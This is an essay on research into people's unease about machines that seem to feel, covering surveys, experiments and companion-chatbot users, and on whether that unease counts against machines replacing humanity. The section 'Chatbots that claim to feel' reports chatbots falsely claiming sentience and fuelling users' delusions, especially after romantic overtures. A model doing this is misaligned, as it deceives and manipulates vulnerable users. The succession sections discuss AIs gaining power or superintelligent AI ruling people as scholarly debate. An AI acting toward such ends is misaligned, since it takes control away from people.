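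In the earlier vignette experiments by Gray and Wegner and by Appel, readers found machines that can feel to be eerier than machines that can plan. In the Corion experiments, autonomy affected perceived threat more than sentience did. This suggests that the distinction between eeriness and threat matters in practice, but the texts also differed, so the wording could explain part of this contrast. An experiment that measured both reactions to the same machine would be more convincing. Pauketat and colleagues leave uncanny feelings to future research.

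They also suggest that an autonomous machine should threaten human distinctiveness more than a sentient one. Earlier research found that people feel more threatened when nonhumans have abilities considered uniquely human than when they have abilities that animals share. Chickens, for example, feel pain but don't govern themselves. This suggestion would fit the harm ratings. But if the same threat caused eeriness, planning machines should be eerier than feeling ones, and they are not. The harm ratings are also weak evidence of a threat to identity because, as Pauketat and colleagues accept, their questions did not separate this threat from practical dangers.

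### Banning sentient AI and giving it rights

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has asked Americans about sentient AI since 2021. In 2023, 69 percent of US adults supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 percent supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. Yet 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 71 percent agreed that it deserves to be treated with respect.

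Support for a ban has since stayed at about the same level. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66 percent of a representative sample of 1,099 adults supported one in late 2024. It gives 62 percent for 2023, probably because AIMS ran two surveys that year, so it's unclear whether support has risen or fallen slightly. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave in 2025 but gives no results from it.

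People can support a ban on sentient AI and still think it deserves rights or respect, because a ban concerns whether anyone should create it, while rights and respect concern how to treat it once it exists. Similarly, someone can want to outlaw the breeding of dogs that struggle to breathe and still want vets to care for those already born. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40 percent supported a ban and also thought that sentient AI deserves respect. For legal rights, the overlap could be as small as 7 percent, so the evidence that many people want both a ban and rights is much weaker.

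People may support a ban on sentient AI out of concern for the machines, since a ban would prevent the creation of machines that could suffer. In a survey of chatbot users, *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) give "I support a global ban on developing sentient AI" as an example of practical moral consideration for AI. The Corion experiments included a similar statement in a scale of caution. The percentage of people who support a ban therefore doesn't show whether their support comes from care, fear or disgust.

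Fear of AI that is said to be sentient is probably common. In a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), 59 percent thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14 percent disagreed. In the Corion experiments, people who expected more harm from AI were more likely to support bans (correlations of .45 to .58).

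The results give no particular reason to think that disgust at the idea of a feeling machine explains the support for a ban found in polls. If disgust were the main reason, a vivid description of such a machine should increase support, but describing Corion as sentient did so only in the smallest of the three experiments that tested this. The results don't rule disgust out, because the researchers didn't ask about it, one of the three statements in their scale concerned AI-enhanced humans, and people are unlikely to change their views on policy after reading about one pleasant assistant.

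Dreksler and colleagues also found much less support for a ban than AIMS did. Only 31 percent of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41 percent disagreed. Part of the gap arises because AIMS excludes people with no opinion from its percentages, but excluding the equivalent people here would raise support only to about 43 percent. "Subjective experience" may also sound less alarming than "sentient," a word that people associate with free will. Dreksler and colleagues also asked about milder policies, such as immediate regulation, which 66 percent supported. Having that option may have made respondents less likely to use the question about a ban to express general worry.

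Forty-one percent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, ten points more than the share who wanted governments to ban it. Some people apparently think building such AI would be wrong but don't want the state to forbid it.

Opinions on banning sentient AI are more relevant to the question of machine successors than eeriness ratings are, because they concern whether such machines should exist. They still aren't judgments about succession, since someone may support a ban only to prevent suffering or accidents, or oppose it because they want sentient companions that never replace anyone.

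### What users of companion chatbots report

If a machine's apparent feelings cause unease, the people most likely to see feelings in a chatbot should be uneasy about it. Gray and Wegner predicted roughly this for emotional chatbots in 2012. Ladak and colleagues found that most people see almost no feeling in ChatGPT, so studying users of companion chatbots is a better test of the prediction.

*Chatbots as social companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) compared 82 regular users of the chatbot Replika, recruited through a Reddit forum for its users, with 135 British and American people who did not use it. Replika has a virtual avatar, so it isn't entirely without a body, but people mainly know it through conversation. The non-users read a description, saw pictures of the app and imagined using it. Both groups answered on scales from 1 to 7.

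| Question | Replika users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| How much the chatbot can experience | 3.60 | 1.96 |
| How conscious it is | 4.00 | 3.01 |
| How comfortable they would be if it really had emotions | 5.46 | 3.05 |
| How good it would be if it became a living being | 5.69 | 2.78 |
| How good it would be to depend on it a lot | 3.91 | 2.29 |

The idea of a chatbot with feelings bothered many non-users, even though they were thinking about an app and not a robot. Asked about emotions, they most often chose the lowest answer on the scale, "very uncomfortable." The gap between users and non-users was large (d of about 1.2). But non-users disliked the whole arrangement, including depending on the chatbot, and some called it sad or artificial. Their discomfort with a chatbot having emotions could partly be discomfort with having a relationship with one.

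Among both users and non-users, people who saw the chatbot as more conscious also thought the relationship was, or would be, better for their social lives. The correlation was .44 for users and .28 for non-users. Guingrich and Graziano present this as evidence against the common assumption that people find humanlike, conscious AI disturbing.

That goes further than the correlations allow, because a chatbot can be both beneficial and eerie. Someone who thinks a chatbot is an empty program has little reason to expect anything from its friendship, while someone who thinks it is conscious could expect to enjoy its company and still find it eerie. The effect also wasn't specific to feelings. When the researchers analyzed users' ratings of consciousness, experience, agency and human likeness together, only removing human likeness made the predictions noticeably worse.

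Manoli and colleagues measured unease in 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Replika users rated their chatbot as much more sentient than ChatGPT users did (5.43 against 2.14, d = 1.09), but they were no more uneasy about it (1.72 against 1.92, p = .55) and were less afraid of it (1.02 against 1.90). Unease was low in both groups compared with Replika users' average ratings for gratitude (7.80) and love (6.61).

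This is the most direct evidence that people can attribute feelings to a chatbot without finding it unnerving. It also suggests that they don't fully believe the chatbot has them. As a group, the Replika users gave their own chatbots a fairly high sentience score, but only 28 percent said that any existing AI is sentient. Manoli and colleagues describe users who form deep attachments while denying that the chatbot has real human qualities. A user who half pretends that a chatbot feels may not experience the conflict that Gray and Wegner had in mind.

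### Whether familiarity explains the comfort

If unease comes from expectation mismatch, it should fade as people get used to machines that seem to feel. The comfortable Replika users fit this prediction, as does Guingrich and Graziano's finding that people who had used the chatbot longer reported slightly more benefit. But people who don't enjoy a chatbot tend to stop using it, so long-term users would be more satisfied even if nobody's feelings changed.

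Surveys of the general public have had mixed results. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023 and found that those more familiar with technology viewed AI more favorably (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). These people may have become familiar with technology because they were already enthusiastic about it.

The 2024 AIMS wave compared its representative sample with 1,510 people from Prolific, who knew AI much better. Sixty-four percent had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the representative sample. The Prolific group also perceived less threat from AI (4.47 against 4.72) and was less likely to support a ban on sentient AI (57 against 66 percent). Participants in the Corion experiments also came from Prolific, so they probably worried less about AI than the public does, although this need not have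 changed the effects of the texts.

Familiarity doesn't clearly account for the difference. In the researchers' statistical breakdown, greater exposure to AI was associated with less perceived threat, but particular experiences, such as having talked with an AI or read a book about AI ethics, were associated with more. Most of the gap remained unexplained. Perceived threat among Americans also rose between 2021 and 2023, while AI was becoming much more common. These surveys did not measure eeriness, so familiarity may still reduce it, but more contact with AI evidently doesn't make everyone feel less threatened.

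### Who chooses a companion

Self-selection is a serious problem for all comparisons between users and other people. Manoli and colleagues found that Replika users were more inclined than ChatGPT users to believe that artificial beings contain a spirit (d = 0.76) and to see minds in things generally (d = 0.50), and were also more positive about AI. People with these traits may have been comfortable with the idea of a machine that feels before they downloaded the app.

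Users' needs may also matter. Many of Guingrich and Graziano's users said they had turned to Replika after bereavement, trauma or isolation, and one said it had probably prevented two suicide attempts. The researchers suggest that people who lack company may see a humanlike mind in a chatbot because they need one. If so, comfort and the perception of feelings would occur together without either causing the other. However, loneliness alone doesn't make people view AI favorably. In the 2023 survey that Hedrih describes, lonelier people had less favorable views of AI's effects on society.

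*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that believing a chatbot is conscious can have practical benefits even when the belief is irrational. The argument is about whether others should correct such beliefs, but it also suggests a motive for holding them. Someone who gets comfort from a chatbot has something to gain from thinking that it cares, so the comfort could lead them to believe it is conscious.

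*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned some participants to talk to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and others to play word games. The two groups did not differ overall in social health, loneliness or relationships. The benefits that Replika users report may therefore depend partly on who becomes a user, or on months of use rather than weeks. How much participants anthropomorphized the chatbot seemed to influence its social effects, but the study did not assign them different beliefs about the chatbot or examine whether it made them uneasy.

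### Chatbots that claim to feel

What a chatbot says also affects whether people think it has feelings. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a small Korean study in which participants read samples of conversation with a chatbot. They rated the chatbot as more likely to be conscious when it showed emotion or reflected on its own thinking, and less likely when it showed knowledge. Differences between the chatbots, and not only between their users, may therefore help explain why Replika and ChatGPT users disagree about sentience.

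The clearest evidence of this influence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examined chatbot conversations in which users developed delusions. All of the users treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed friendship or romantic interest. In every log but one, the chatbot claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages.

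These users were extreme cases, so they don't show how common such beliefs are. But they do show that people can be firmly convinced that a machine feels and be attached to it rather than averse, and that half pretending can't explain every case of comfort. The chatbots also returned the users' affection, which neither the supercomputer nor Corion could do for a reader. Someone who hears that a machine feels fear may wonder what it will do, whereas a machine that claims to love someone has given that person an answer, even if the claim is false.

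Researchers could separate the effects of a chatbot's behavior from those of familiarity and self-selection by randomly assigning people who have never used a companion chatbot to one that either claims or denies having feelings. They could ask participants how eerie they find the chatbot on the first day and again after several months. They would also have to keep surveying participants who stop using it.

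## Whether unease is evidence against machine successors

Some people want machines to replace humanity, an idea that seems to repel most of those who hear it. Whether that reaction is a reason to reject machine successors depends on what causes it. The same is true of the milder unease that psychologists have measured toward machines with humanlike minds.

### The dispute over succession

In September 2025 the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor," an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Faggella asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as a torch that may not be its best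 carrier. In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page had already accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over.

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, makes a more careful case for replacing humanity with artificial minds. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant capacity that natural minds have, including consciousness, but without human failings such as cruelty. He also argues that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. Resources are limited, and he thinks they could support much better artificial lives than human ones, so he concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the last, and anyone who wanted children could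 still have them.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks succession will happen whether or not we approve. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: nobody governs humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. He said we can choose to be proud of these machines as our offspring, or decide that they aren't us and be horrified. Patel accepted all four reasons, but the idea of kinship did little to reassure him. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them.

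Some people are already horrified by the idea of machine successors. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer). Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took him to mean that machines should replace humans, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, expects that the average person would find the views expressed at the symposium repugnant. She also argues against them on the grounds that value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to humans.

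Handing control to machines is different from human extinction, although the two are often discussed together. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes someone at a big AI company who expects a superintelligent AI to rule people permanently and hopes it will be benevolent. He doesn't want this but prefers it to everyone's death. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, writes that even this kind of handover is extremely unpopular with the public.

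### Kass on the wisdom of repugnance

The best-known defense of trusting such reactions is an essay on cloning that the bioethicist Leon Kass published in 1997, soon after the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, was announced. In a longer version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) concedes that revulsion "is not an argument" but claims that in crucial cases it is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason can't fully put into words. He argues that nobody can fully justify the horror of incest or cannibalism, and that we don't find the horror suspect for that reason. He calls widespread revulsion "prima facie evidence" of a violation, meaning that it stands until someone rebuts it.

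One objection to treating unease as evidence is that people have felt disgust at things they now accept. An essay by Next Nature gives the example of gay marriage, which might have seemed impossible and undesirable to people born in the nineteenth century. The essay also compares the fear of humanlike products with xenophobia and racism. Kass admits that some past repugnance has faded, though "not always for the better." He replies that other repugnance was right, and few people would want to lose their horror at rape or at the mutilation of corpses. Because disgust has been right in some cases and wrong in others, its record can't settle a new one.

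He later made a weaker claim. In an interview included in The Aquila Report's *The Meaning of the Gosnell Trial*, he called repugnance a "wake-up call" and said that such passions contain a "germ of insight." This claim is easier to accept because it only requires people to look for the reason behind a feeling before dismissing it.

Kass insists that cloning repels people because they sense a violation of things they rightly hold dear, not because it is strange or new. According to the expectation mismatch explanation, however, strangeness is what makes a feeling machine unsettling. If that explanation is correct, unease about machines with feelings isn't the kind of repugnance that Kass defends.

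If the unease faded as such machines became common, that would do little to show that it was mistaken, because people can get used to bad things as well as good ones. Kass complains that films and jokes had made people more accepting of cloning, and he quotes Dostoevsky's character Raskolnikov, who says that man gets used to everything.

### When a feeling counts as evidence

Unease about machine successors is evidence that they would be bad only if people are more likely to feel it when the successors would be bad than when they would be good. "Bad" here means that replacing humanity with them would make the future worse than if humanity continued. Even strong unease is very weak evidence if it is almost as likely in both cases, just as a loud smoke alarm is very weak evidence of a fire if it goes off during 84 percent of fires and 80 percent of ordinary dinners.

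Unease is weak evidence against a successor if people feel it about good and bad ones almost equally often. Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that there are 200 possible kinds of successor, 100 bad and 100 good, so the chance of a bad one starts at 50 percent. If people are uneasy about 84 of the bad ones and 80 of the good ones, then 84 of the 164 that make them uneasy are bad, or about 51 percent. Learning that people are uneasy about a successor therefore raises the chance that it is bad by only about one percentage point.

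Now suppose people are uneasy about 80 of the bad successors and 20 of the good ones. Then 80 of the 100 successors that unsettle them are bad, so the chance that an unsettling successor is bad rises to 80 percent. The table adds a third invented case, in which people start confident that the successors would be good. It also shows what to conclude if people stay calm.

| Invented case | Uneasy if bad | Uneasy if good | Chance of "bad" at first | Chance if people are uneasy | Chance if people are calm |
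|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unease hardly depends on whether successors are bad | 84% | 80% | 50% | 51% | 44% |
| Unease depends strongly on it | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Unease depends strongly on it, but bad successors are unlikely | 80% | 20% | 10% | 31% | 3% |

Unease is slightly more common in the first case than it ever is in the second, but it is far weaker evidence. Its strength as evidence depends on the ratio of the two percentages, which is 1.05 in the first case and 4 in the second. We multiply the odds that the successors are bad by this ratio. Kass's examples of horror at incest and murder show that some terrible things repel people. To know how strong this evidence is, we would also need to know how often harmless things repel them.

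Kass could answer that the number of people who feel the repugnance matters too. It does if they react independently. With a likelihood ratio of 1.05 per person, 14 uneasy people would roughly double the odds that the successors are bad, and 100 would raise the chance from 50 percent to about 99 percent. But if all 100 are uneasy because they have seen the same films, or because they all expect machines not to feel, the other 99 reactions add almost no evidence to the first.

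Nobody can measure the real percentages, because there are no machine successors to check the reactions against. Experiments can still help indirectly by showing which features of a machine make people more uneasy. We can then ask whether a successor with those features would be worse.

### Feeling successors and unfeeling ones

Gray and Wegner found that machines that feel unsettle people more than machines that plan, as did Appel and colleagues. Grundke and colleagues note that people are also less willing to accept machines that feel.

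On many philosophical views, machines that can feel would make better successors than machines that can't, even though they cause more unease. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, cite Peter Singer's view that if sentient beings only ever exist on Earth, how well the universe goes depends entirely on how well their lives go. On this view, a civilization of brilliant machines that felt nothing would be worth no more than an empty planet, because nothing could go well or badly for anyone in it. Machines that felt could have lives worth living. Faggella's image of the flame relies on the same idea, and so does a common fear about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning in debates about AI risk, found speakers who argued that the end of every conscious mind would be a moral disaster.

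If value depends on experience, people are most uneasy about the kind of machine that would make the better successor. This is an inference from the data, since participants in these experiments did not compare successors.

Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 of 200 possible successors feel nothing and would therefore all be bad. The other 100 can feel, and half of them would be bad because their lives would be miserable. The chance that a successor is bad is then 75 percent. If people are uneasy about 70 percent of the happy successors, 70 percent of the miserable ones and 30 percent of the unfeeling ones, they are uneasy about 100 in total, of which 65 are bad. Learning that people are uneasy about a successor should therefore lower our estimate of the chance that it is bad from 75 percent to 65 percent.

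The experiments also suggest that eeriness is a poor guide to danger. Sutton's argument for succession depends on machines becoming intelligent enough to gain power, which would take planning far more than feeling. Yet describing a machine as able to plan made it only a little eerier. People's stated beliefs about harm were somewhat more sensitive to the danger, since the autonomous Corion made AI seem slightly more harmful. Someone who worries that machines will seize control should give more weight to those beliefs than to eeriness.

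The argument from experience has no force for people who don't think value depends on experience. Lavazza and Vilaça say humanity's heirs should be at least sentient or rational, so a machine that only reasons might qualify. They also suggest that successors without consciousness could preserve human knowledge for any extraterrestrials who came to Earth. Someone who agrees with Samuel that human value is value to humans may think feeling and unfeeling successors would be equally bad. People's greater unease about the feeling ones would then be irrelevant, because those successors would be no worse.

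### Machines that suffer and people who cannot feel

A defender of the unease can reply that a machine with feelings is a moral risk because, unlike a machine that can only plan, it may have a claim to moral consideration. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) points out that an AI able to suffer could have a claim to be a moral patient, a being to which we have duties. Making it work without regard for its well-being might amount to forced labor. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) reports that most people would grant conscious AI some moral consideration, though less than they would grant humans.

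Gray and Wegner note that people ascribe moral rights to beings they see as capable of experience and that "it seems strange to confer rights to robots." They leave open whether moral intuitions have anything to do with the uncanny valley.

The reply works better as a reason for caution about building feeling machines than as an argument against succession. A being that can suffer can usually also enjoy things, and whether it would be a good successor depends on which it would mostly do. Unease would track this only if people were more uneasy about miserable machines than about happy ones. In the last invented example, suppose they were uneasy about 90 percent of the miserable feeling successors, 50 percent of the happy ones and, as before, 30 percent of the unfeeling ones. Learning that people were uneasy about a successor would then leave the chance that it was bad at 75 percent. Even a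 difference this large would only stop unease from lowering that chance.

People may make this distinction. The mild reaction to the contented Corion suggests they might, but none of these experiments compared how eerie people find happy and miserable machines.

If preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, an unfeeling successor would be safer than one that feels, and the participants' unease would match the moral ranking. But this view gives little support to anyone who doesn't want humanity to be replaced. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss anti-natalists, who hold that pain outweighs the value of any possible life and conclude that humanity should end.

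The reply also has a more self-interested version. Shiller's argument works only for machines that can benefit from the resources people would give up. An unfeeling planner might take the land and energy, but it wouldn't benefit from them. A feeling machine could have a moral claim to them, and perhaps people sense this. If they do, their unease responds to a real conflict of interest. But the conflict doesn't show who ought to win, and a machine with a claim on what we own doesn't necessarily make the world worse.

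Another reply starts from Gray and Wegner's third experiment, in which a man who could not feel also made readers uneasy. People may therefore object to a mind that doesn't suit its owner, whether it belongs to a computer that feels or a man who doesn't, rather than to feeling in general. If people thought of machine successors as humanity's children, as Sutton recommends, they might expect the machines to feel and be more disturbed by those that didn't. Their unease would then be consistent with the views on which experience matters.

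This would help the defender less than it seems to. If people recoil from a feeling successor when they think of it as a machine, and from an unfeeling one when they think of it as a descendant, their unease depends partly on a label, which doesn't affect how well the successor's life would go. The unfeeling man may also have seemed dangerous, so we can't be sure people would react to an unfeeling descendant the same way.

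Someone who treats unease as evidence against machine successors can still argue that machines differ from descendants in more than name. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people who hope for a posthuman future want its inhabitants to be transformed humans, perhaps with minds uploaded to computers, and reject successors that are simply AI. For them, continuity with present people is part of what makes a successor acceptable. Unease would then be relevant if it responded to a real lack of continuity, but the experiments could not test whether it does, because none of the machines they described had a human past.

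### From one machine to the end of humanity

This reasoning depends on unease about a single machine having some bearing on succession, which is doubtful. Kass was writing about repugnance at human cloning as a practice, including the mass production of people and parents raising their own genetic twins, rather than how it feels to meet a clone. The equivalent here would be repugnance at the replacement of humanity, but Gray and Wegner asked only about a particular robot, computer or man.

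Surveys are slightly more relevant, but most of their questions are about what will happen. In the 2023 AIMS survey, which *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes, 47.9 percent of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Someone who makes this forecast may think the machines left behind would be a disaster, an improvement or nothing of value.

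A judgment about succession depends on many things that a paragraph about a supercomputer leaves out, such as whether people die early or have fewer children, whether they agree to it, whether the machines have good lives and whether the machines keep anything that humans care about. Sutton told Patel that he is open to change because humanity's record is poor. Patel replied that someone unhappy under the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it, since the Bolshevik Revolution was a change too. The readers of the supercomputer text knew even less, because they had not been told that anything would be replaced.

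Whether people accept machine successors can also depend on the alternative. Lavazza and Vilaça believe that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should save it from extinction if we can. Yet they propose building artificial heirs in case an incurable virus or a ruined climate makes survival impossible. Someone could share their view and still be unable to sit in a room with an android. Conversely, the Replika users who felt almost no unease about their chatbots might be appalled if chatbots replaced their grandchildren.

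Unease about individual machines bears directly on succession because it could make the last humans' lives worse. Shiller's principle applies only when benefiting future generations requires comparatively little sacrifice from present people, so he needs the last humans to live in reasonable comfort. He expects that they won't be lonely, because they will have one another and their "artificial progeny" for company. If they found that company eerie, replacement would require a greater sacrifice. Next Nature also treats unease as a harm, advising designers to prevent it where possible.

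The discomfort is probably not large enough to defeat Shiller's argument on its own terms. Machines that feel have mostly scored near or below the middle of the eeriness scales, and the discomfort would end with the last humans, while the benefits he imagines would continue for every later generation. Even if unease is bad for the people who feel it, that isn't evidence that they are right. A child's fear of the dentist makes the visit unpleasant, but it doesn't show that the treatment is harmful.

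An experiment could test unease about machine successors more directly. Participants would read about a future in which machines have peacefully replaced humanity. Some would read that the machines feel nothing, others that they have happy lives, and others that they live in constant misery. Half of each group would read that people had agreed to the change, and the other half that they had not. Everyone would rate how uneasy the future made them and separately judge whether it was worse than one in which humanity had survived.

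On almost every moral view, a world of miserable machines is worse than a world of happy ones, so we can test whether people's unease reflects that difference. If people were equally uneasy about both worlds, we would have little reason to trust their unease on harder questions. If they were much more uneasy about the miserable machines, their unease would deserve more weight, though no result could prove that machine successors would be good or bad.

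## Whether unease that comes from threatened identity can be set aside

People who are relaxed about powerful AI often attribute other people's fear of it to prejudice. The economist Robin Hanson writes in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that the fear is partly ignorance and dislike of change, but also that some people "recoil from the very idea of a metal mind." According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up AI, traces loyalty to "team human" to a genetic preference for our own group. He says this preference starts with family and widens to tribe, nation and species.

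Remarks like these suggest a debunking argument, an argument that a belief or feeling lacks support because its cause has no connection with whether it is correct. Applied to machine successors, it has three steps:

1. People are uneasy about machine successors because such machines threaten what makes humans distinctive.
2. People would feel this threat whether the successors would be good or bad.
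3. So the unease is no evidence about whether the successors would be good.

The third step follows from the first two, because a feeling that is equally likely in both cases can't help us tell them apart. But each of the first two steps is open to doubt.

### When the cause of a belief matters

The cause of a belief is often irrelevant to whether it is true. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* cites the suggestion that Karl Marx developed his views on alienation because he had an agonizing skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if he did, his views could be right, and anyone who wants to reject them has to find flaws in his reasons. Rejecting them because of the disease would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which confuses what caused a belief with what supports it.

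Someone who opposes machine successors because most people would never agree to them is in Marx's position. A sense of threat may have led them to the argument, but we can assess the argument without knowing that. The debunking argument applies to people who have only the feeling, or who treat it as a sign that something is wrong. They have offered no separate reasons to examine, so whether their unease can be set aside depends on what it responds to.

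Hanson mostly respects this limit. After suggesting that fear of AI is partly prejudice, he argues against particular fears, such as sudden mass unemployment and violent revolution. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith sets out Hanson's wider argument. Hanson holds that people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people and seize property, and to have values that would make the future worthless. He considers both beliefs false, so he concludes that the extra fear must be partiality toward our own group.

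Carlsmith points out that nearly everything depends on the claim that the expectations are false. If a man likes murder and is gaining power, we are right to fear him for being different. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have roughly human values from the fact that companies will train them to fit into the human economy. The charge of prejudice can only come after someone has shown that the machines wouldn't be dangerous or bad.

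There is also a more general doubt about using psychology to discredit moral reactions. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares ethics with mathematics. Causes that science can detect don't fully explain competent mathematical beliefs, since people believe the right answers partly because they can see that they are right. The same applies to ethics if there are ethical truths and people sometimes recognize them. A questionnaire can show that people feel threatened, but not whether they have also noticed something that matters. Finding a psychological cause for the unease is therefore not enough to dismiss it, though this is no reason to trust it.

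### Does threatened identity cause the unease?

The evidence that threatened identity causes the unease mostly concerns how robots look. The mediation results on blurred boundaries came from showing people photographs of robots, without describing the robots as having minds. People who heard De Freitas's argument for machine minds were also more comfortable with robots than people who heard the opposite argument. Threatened identity may therefore explain little of the uncanny valley of mind.

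Threatened identity could still explain unease about succession. A machine successor would take humans' place, while a computer that feels hunger leaves them in charge, so the successor would plausibly hurt people's sense of being special much more. But nobody has tested this, so a debunker who relies on it is guessing.

The first step also has to mean that threatened identity causes nearly all of the unease, because if it causes only part, the unease is still evidence, though weaker. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people would be uneasy about any machine successor because it threatens their identity. The other 40 react to what the successor is like, and 32 of them would be uneasy about a bad one but only 8 about a good one. A bad successor would then make 92 people uneasy, and a good one 68.

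If the chance of a bad successor starts at 50 percent, learning that one randomly chosen person is uneasy raises it to 57.5 percent. If that person had been chosen from the 40 alone, it would have risen to 80 percent. The threat to identity therefore makes unease much weaker evidence, but not worthless. A poll of all 100 people would still be very informative to anyone who knew these figures in advance, since 92 people would be uneasy if the successor were bad and 68 if it were good, but in reality nobody knows the figures.

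### Is losing a distinctive place a real loss?

The second step has a problem if what people feel threatened with losing is worth having. Someone leaving a house after forty years might be just as sad whether the new house was better or worse. We couldn't judge the new house by their sadness, but we could see from it that they were losing something by moving. Similarly, a sense of threat that people would feel about every machine successor can't help us choose between successors, but it could correctly reflect a loss that all of them would bring.

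Whether people would be harmed depends on what they would lose. If they would lose only their uniqueness, the harm seems small. A person who learns that a machine can also feel or write poetry can still do everything they could do before. Their disappointment is like that of a child who is no longer the tallest in the class, and it is hard to see how it could count for much against billions of good lives.

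Losing control of our own affairs is more serious. Hanson describes a future in which AIs slowly become richer than people, who still live comfortably but no longer run civilization. He notes that many critics would find this unacceptable even if the AIs had earned their positions under the rules that now decide which humans run things. People also object to foreign rule when the foreigners govern well, and we don't usually dismiss that as vanity, so the critics may care about more than rank.

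Complete replacement would also end the languages, families and unfinished projects that people hope to pass on. Nobody would be left to miss them, so it is hard to say who would bear the loss. Still, people who write wills care about what happens after they die, and most of us think that is reasonable.

### Bernard Williams on loyalty to one's own kind

A defender of the unease can therefore reply that human identity is a legitimate interest, not a bias. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this idea in a late lecture, *The Human Prejudice*. He argues that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. So people can favor humans without believing that humans are the most important beings in existence. Humans are more important to us, which he finds unsurprising.

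Critics object that "she's human" is no better as a reason than "she's white." Williams replies that people have used the two reasons differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence and morals, because race alone sounded irrelevant. But when we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone, without asking how intelligent they are.

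He then imagines different kinds of benevolent aliens arriving. In one version, their faces crawl with what look like worms, and they want to live fairly closely with us. In another, they look pleasant and are much better than we are at running peaceful societies, so they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. In the last, they study our history fairly and conclude that this part of the universe will not improve until we are gone.

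Williams expects people to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters might organize under the banner "Defend humanity," which he thinks would be an ethical appeal to loyalty to one's species. He thinks we already rely on that loyalty whenever we give someone special consideration for being human, but we never have to say so because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply. If we replace the last group of aliens with artificial minds, the case looks very similar to Shiller's proposal that humanity should make way for better lives.

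The aliens with repulsive faces are more relevant to unease. Williams stipulates that they are kind, so he doesn't treat their looks as a sign of bad character. But he suggests that we and they might be too different to share a life, and that the best we could manage might be a non-aggression pact and some distance. Disgust would then matter because it affects whether two kinds of being can live together. Someone could accept this about machines and still deny that unease is any evidence of how well the machines' lives would go.

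### The objection from exclusion

Williams admits that people have often used group loyalty to excuse excluding others, and he mentions the coercion, lies and violence that go with it. As Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Peter Singer replied that we should reject our "tribal instincts" and join whichever side is right, even against our own species. Singer added that it is far-fetched to imagine that a fair judge would ever find it necessary to remove us.

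The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that racists could have left out the false claims and appealed to race alone. Grau answers that Williams was describing how racism has actually worked, not how it had to work. Grau reads Williams fairly, but Savulescu's objection still holds. We wouldn't think better of a racist who gave up the false claims and said he was simply loyal to white people. Williams himself grants that favoring humans may still be a prejudice, despite this difference from racism.

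A more useful question is whom the loyalty harms. Racial exclusion took jobs, votes and safety from living people, whereas a decision never to build machine successors takes nothing from anyone who exists. Parents may spend their savings on their own child instead of a stranger's, but they may not steal the stranger's medicine. By the same standard, loyalty could justify declining to create our own replacements, but not enslaving or destroying machines with feelings once they existed.

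Parents who save their own child first needn't think that other children's lives are worth less. Loyalty to humanity can likewise give us a reason to resist replacement without showing that a world of machines would be worse. According to Grau, Savulescu similarly allows that self-interest could justify people in resisting superior beings, but also says that we might have reason to create such beings instead of continuing the human line.

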